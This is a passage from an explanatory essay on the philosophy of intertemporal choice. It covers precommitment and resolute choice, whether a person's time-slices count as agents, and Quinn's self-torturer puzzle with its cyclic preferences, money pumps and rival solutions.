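If the earlier Irene expects to give up, she compares 4 with 1 and calls the dentist. Piper describes this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and the outcome is indeed worse for both Irenes than the diet without the wire. But only the later Irene is tempted to defect. The earlier one likes the diet best and calls the dentist only because she can't trust the later one.

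Gold gives a similar example about biscuits. Before and after tea, she prefers one biscuit to none, and none to two. After eating the first biscuit, she will want a second. If she foresees this and can't commit to stopping at one, she eats none, though at all three times she prefers one biscuit to none.

Edward McClennen's remedy is resolute choice, or carrying out an earlier plan even when one's present preferences favour departing from it. A resolute Irene sticks to her diet, so she never needs her jaw wired, and both Irenes do better than under precommitment (5 and 3 instead of 4 and 1). In Piper's account of his view, the later Irene has an incentive to cooperate because she knows that she would otherwise have had her jaw wired, and gratitude and relief can be powerful motives.

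But by the time Irene wants to abandon the diet, it is too late to wire her jaw in advance. She is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 5. If gratitude makes sticking to the diet more attractive than abandoning it, the table's numbers are wrong and she isn't tempted. If the table already includes her gratitude, sticking to the diet means choosing the option she likes less. Stefánsson denies that this can ever be rational. He adds that anyone who recommends it to a single person over time will find it hard not to recommend it to strangers in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where most theorists think defecting is rational.

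Defenders of resolutions often say that Irene shouldn't reconsider hers. Richard Holton, for instance, argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution one made to resist a temptation. As Gold observes, this doesn't help Irene once she has started to reconsider, and her having made the resolution is a clue that her judgement has probably shifted by now.

### Are time-slices agents?

All of this treats a person at one time as an agent that can choose, predict and defect. A commenter on *On Defecting On Yourself* rejects this and prefers to think of himself as one entity extended through time. In his view, tomorrow's self is as much a part of him as his right hand, and today's self should no more conflict with tomorrow's than one of his hands with the other.

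At the other extreme, Jamison and Wegener propose in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice* that a person's future selves really are separate persons. They cite neuroscientific studies suggesting that people use similar brain systems to imagine their own futures and to think about other people's minds. This is weak support for such a strong claim. Even if a person needs the same skills to predict herself next year as to predict her neighbour, it doesn't follow that next year's self is somebody else.

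The saving example works even if she is the same person throughout, as long as she decides on day five by the weights she has that day and can't decide earlier. Gold likewise uses time-slices to model choice without committing to the view that people are literally made of temporal parts. So the commenter's remark is better as advice than as an objection, because it describes someone who has stopped giving the present extra weight, and such a person would save.

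The objection does more to weaken the claim that defecting is rational. If a person can ask only what she should do now, given what she wants now, she has to spend. Gold argues that this overlooks the plans people make for themselves as persons who last over time. In what Gold calls team reasoning, the person at one moment, or time-slice, can identify with the whole person, ask what that person should do over time, and then do her part. This differs from caring more about later selves because she treats the decision as the whole person's rather than her present self's.

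Johanna Thoma has posed a dilemma for accounts of this kind. If time-slices all belong to one agent, her latest preferences would seem to replace her earlier ones, as they do when anyone changes her mind. If they are separate agents, today's time-slice can complain that somebody else has imposed a plan it never agreed to. Gold answers by distinguishing the relations among time-slices from the relation each has to the person. She compares the current time-slice to a government that holds office for a while. It can repeal its predecessors' laws, but it is supposed to govern for the whole nation, including citizens not yet born.

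In the saving example, a person who counts all her days equally gains 0.5 each time she saves, while the time-slice that does the saving loses 0.25. Gold accepts that a choice based on either figure can be instrumentally rational, meaning that it suits the chooser's ends, because the time-slice and the person have different ends. Showing that she ought to save requires a further reason for her to identify with the person who will enjoy the fund.

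## Is Quinn's self-torturer the same problem?

In the saving example, each time-slice gives its own day extra weight and leaves the saving to the others. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who can ruin his life through a series of small choices without favouring the present.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a medical device that passes an electric current through the wearer's body. Its settings are numbered from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one to the next that the wearer can't feel the difference. Quinn's "self-torturer" agrees to wear the device permanently. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and get $10,000, but he can never turn it back down.

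Every week the self-torturer can become $10,000 richer and feel no worse, so he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial. But settings far enough apart do feel different. If he turns it every week for a little over nineteen years, he will have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give the money back to return to 0. He can find this out in advance, because at the start of each week he can try out other settings before the dial goes back to where it was. He also does what he judges best every time, so his will isn't weak. Quinn thought most of us resemble him in some way. For instance, we like to eat but also care about how we look.

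The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the case to an example of Derek Parfit's. The encyclopedia's version pays $1,000 a day for ten years but has the same structure.

### A ranking that runs in a circle

Let each number stand for living at that setting with the money earned on the way there. The self-torturer prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. A utility function *u* would have to satisfy

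*u*(0) < *u*(1) < *u*(2) < … < *u*(999) < *u*(1,000) < *u*(0).

That would make *u*(0) smaller than itself, so no such function exists. Choosing different numbers can't help, because the contradiction depends only on their order.

Andreou shows how ordinary concerns could produce a ranking like this. Suppose someone is deciding how many bites of brownie to eat this month, from 1 to 300. More bites are better for her enjoyment and fewer are better for her diet, so each concern ranks the options transitively. She puts her diet first unless the difference between two options is too small to show in her appearance, and then she goes by enjoyment. She therefore prefers two bites to one, three to two, and so on up to 300, but she also prefers one bite to 300. The self-torturer's preferences could come from a similar rule about pain and money.

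### Who is defecting against whom?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kuhn suggests viewing the case as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, each a stage of one person's life. Turning the dial is defecting. Whatever the other stages do, this week's stage gains $10,000 for the person by turning it, with no felt increase in pain. But all the stages would rather that none of them turned the dial than that all of them did.

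Kuhn notes that the players move in turn and that each step is imperceptible, but points out that both features can also occur among several people. People who live around a lake may each dump rubbish in it after seeing what their neighbours have done, and one more can makes no perceptible difference to the water.

The self-torturer's payoffs fit the prisoner's dilemma, but his time-slices can all have the same preferences about his whole life. A present-biased saver wants on day one to save on day five, but changes her mind when day five comes. The self-torturer can think from the beginning that he should go from setting 500 to 501 if he ever reaches 500, and still think so when he gets there. He need not value this week's comfort or wealth above next year's.

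Players who share a transitive ranking of outcomes can't be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each switch to defection would move them up the ranking, so they would prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The self-torturer makes a thousand switches, each of which he prefers to make, and ends up with an outcome he ranks below his starting point. This is possible only because his ranking is cyclic.

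The self-torturer doesn't want everyone to cooperate either, because that would leave him at 0 with no money. He would presumably accept a current he could barely feel for a few hundred thousand dollars. Kuhn makes a similar point about the "tragedy of the commons", in which herdsmen ruin a shared pasture because each gains by grazing his own cow there. The pasture can support a few cows without harm, so keeping them all off would waste it.

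Andreou calls choosers of this sort "impartially benevolent free riders". Her example is J, who wants to fit into size 32 trousers again and whose time-slices each care equally about every part of J's life. Passing up a bite of brownie today will make at most a trivial difference to J's appearance, while eating it will give J some pleasure. Today's time-slice can therefore decide to eat it and put off the diet. The others can reason the same way, and J never fits into the trousers.

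Whether to call this a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the players must have conflicting ends. Andreou drops that requirement because players without conflicting ends can still each do what seems best and reach a result they all consider worse. J's time-slices agree with one another, but each has to weigh J's appearance against J's enjoyment, so the conflict is within each time-slice.

On that broader definition, the self-torturer is in a prisoner's dilemma too, but the cause is different. The saver would save if she stopped giving the present extra weight. The self-torturer doesn't have that bias, and Kuhn accepts that caring about one's overall well-being doesn't by itself remove the argument for turning the dial.

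### Three kinds of incoherence

The person at Kavka's snack counter, the present-biased saver and the self-torturer all end up with an outcome they rank below another they could have had, but they violate different requirements of coherence in getting there.

| | Snack buyer | Present-biased saver | Self-torturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | One for each subagent | One for each time-slice | One, which stays the same |
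| Transitive? | Yes, each of them | Yes, each of them | No |
| Conflict | Between rankings held at one time | Between rankings held at different times | Within the ranking |
| Demand broken | Not to choose an option that is worse by all one's standards | Not to abandon a plan when nothing unexpected has happened | Not to have cyclic preferences |

A money pump, or series of preferred trades that ends in a sure loss, works differently in each case and is simplest for the self-torturer. Quinn's device can't be turned back, but suppose somebody sold him a way to do it. At setting 1,000 he would pay his $10 million and a little more to return to 0, where he would again prefer 1. He could repeat this cycle, losing money each time and spending years in pain, without his preferences ever changing. If he foresaw this and refused to repeat it, he would at some point have to turn down a setting he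 prefers to the one he has.

A trader can exploit the saver only if the saver's preferences change. On day four, saving on day five is worth 0.25 to her, so she would pay 0.1 for a contract that forces her to do it. On day five, not saving is worth 0.25 to her, so she would pay another 0.1 to cancel the contract. She has then lost 0.2 and spends on day five, as she would have anyway. This works only if she doesn't foresee on day four that she will cancel.

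If both sides of the snack buyer must agree to a trade, nobody can money-pump her. Each trade would move her up both rankings, so no series of trades can bring her back to where she started. If her sides took turns being in charge, a trader could profit by selling the granola bar to one and the gelato to the other, for a fee each time. But in Kavka's game they act together, and she loses the sherbet she could have had.

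### Making a plan and keeping to it

Most people would advise the self-torturer to turn the dial a few times and stop before the pain gets bad. This advice is harder to justify than it sounds, because he would prefer the next setting wherever he stops.

Quinn's solution was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) quotes him as saying that a reasonable strategy that "correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still ...". This is a form of resolute choice, and the self-torturer has a better reason to keep to his plan than Irene had to keep to her diet. Her preferences had changed by the time she wanted to give up. If he plans to stop at 300, he knows from the start that he will prefer 301, so he learns nothing new when he gets there. Even so, by stopping he gives up $10,000 to avoid an increase in pain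 that he wouldn't feel.

Bratman defended such plans by appealing to regret. If the self-torturer abandons his plan at 300, he will have no better reason to stop later, so he should expect to continue to 1,000 and wish he had kept to the plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, ask why a rational person should expect to go so far when he knows the last setting is unacceptable. Suppose he plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead. He is richer, feels the same, and has the result he prefers, so it is hard to see what he did wrong.

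White has a more damaging objection. A self-torturer might never make a plan, assume he will stop in time, and end up in agony at 1,000. He hasn't broken a plan, but he has plainly gone wrong. His mistake can't just be the lack of a plan, because another man without one might stop at a sensible setting. White proposes to judge the self-torturer by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the beginning, whether or not he adopted any. This standard covers the man without a plan, but many stopping points would have been reasonable, so it may not identify the week in which he first goes wrong.

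### Are his preferences a mistake?

A defender of standard decision theory can say that the self-torturer should never have had these preferences. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) defend the standard theory against Quinn in *Self torture and group beneficence*. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report the argument, the self-torturer tries the settings in different orders and records how often he describes each as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Since he describes the first and last settings differently, the frequencies must differ between some neighbouring settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent. Arntzenius and McCarthy think he should treat this as evidence that the second hurts slightly more, even if he can't feel the difference. On this view, each $10,000 comes with some added pain, and eventually the added pain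 will be too much to accept for the money.

Suppose undoing all the pain at 1,000 is worth $20 million to him. Each of the 1,000 steps then adds, on average, pain worth $20,000 to undo, and he gets only $10,000 for it. He may still do well to take some early steps. Richard Yetter Chappell observes in *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) that money is worth less to a person the more of it he has, so the first few payments may be worth the pain even if the average one isn't. But if the total is $20 million, at least one step must add pain worth $20,000 or more to undo. He should refuse that step even if nobody will ever offer him another.

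Quinn's defender must deny that the harms of the steps add up to the harm of the whole. If every setting *n* did a definite amount of harm *h*(*n*), the step to the next setting would add *h*(*n* + 1) − *h*(*n*), and the thousand steps would add up to *h*(1,000) − *h*(0). So the defender has to deny that every setting has such a number. The self-torturer compares settings two at a time by how they feel, and he can find no difference between each setting and the next but still find one between 0 and 1,000.

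Tenenbaum and Raffman accept this kind of discontinuity. They doubt that the self-torturer must care how often he would use a description, because he might care only about how he feels now. They also think the puzzle survives if each step increases the pain very slightly, since people would reasonably accept a large sum for a slight increase but no sum for lasting agony.

One objection to this version is that money has diminishing returns, so the payments will eventually be worth too little to justify another step. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may want to give everything back before he reaches that point. But if he had a utility function, no step before that point would lower his total, so it couldn't fall below where it started. Their reply therefore works only if he doesn't have a utility function, which is what's in dispute.

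Tenenbaum and Raffman have a stronger case in Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the self-torturer's at one of the middle settings. Experimenters make him a one-time offer of $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Surely he may accept. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series but may take any one step offered in isolation, a principle they call Non-Segmentation. Standard theory rules this out, because taking a step and refusing it have the same utilities whether or not other choices surround them. If the self-torturer should refuse a particular step, the theory implies that Barry should refuse it too.

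Refusing the payment looks especially silly because it is so large. Refusal is less absurd with the invented figures, since Barry would be turning down $10,000 to avoid a permanent harm, and avoiding it is worth at least $20,000 to him. A critic can still ask how avoiding a change he never feels could be worth that much.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. She thinks each cigarette is worth its risk but a lifetime of smoking isn't. Samuelson's colleague had the opposite attitude, refusing a single gamble but wanting a hundred. According to standard theory, if her preferences are stable and every cigarette is equally pleasant, her only rational options are to smoke always or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too strict, because someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems rational.

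### Stopping without a plan

Their own solution relies on what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A writer must spend many hours typing, but she could have read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon and still finished the book. If she reads another article every time she prefers that to writing, she will never finish. She also never reaches a moment at which she must type or fail, unlike someone who needs to buy milk on the way home and has already passed six of the seven shops.

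On this account, the self-torturer has one vague project of living without much pain and another of making enough money. Rationality requires him to take adequate means to both. It also permits him to stop in a given week, even though he would prefer the next setting, because he could never carry out the first project if stopping were never permitted. If he goes all the way to 1,000, his choices are irrational as a series, though none is irrational alone. Barry does not face a series of choices, so he has no comparable reason to refuse.

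The account applies to a man who never made a plan, and it allows someone who planned to stop at 25 to stop at 26. It doesn't specify which week to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer needs no further method. People who browse the web before writing a memo, for example, usually stop in time without calculating the last safe second.

Chappell objects in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague. Less pain is better at every level, even once we meet a vague standard like "relatively pain-free", so the self-torturer can weigh each increase in pain against the money.

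Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, develops a similar defence of standard theory. In his model, each turn of the dial adds 5 units of utility from money, while the disutility of the pain grows by about a third. Total utility peaks at setting 10, so the self-torturer should stop there. In real life, he can't say exactly where the peak is. Elson compares this to the sorites paradox. It seems plausible that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, but repeating that step leads to the false conclusion that a few grains are a heap. Likewise, "the next setting is better" seems true at every setting but must be false somewhere. The self-torturer should pick a setting in the blurry region around the peak, since anywhere else is clearly too early or too late.

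This explains why the self-torturer can't find the right place to stop even if there is one. But Elson's model assumes that each step makes the pain at least slightly worse, and he concedes that Quinn's original version is harder. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, and the next setting feels exactly the same, it is difficult to justify ever refusing the $10,000. Elson doesn't think anyone has fully solved that version.
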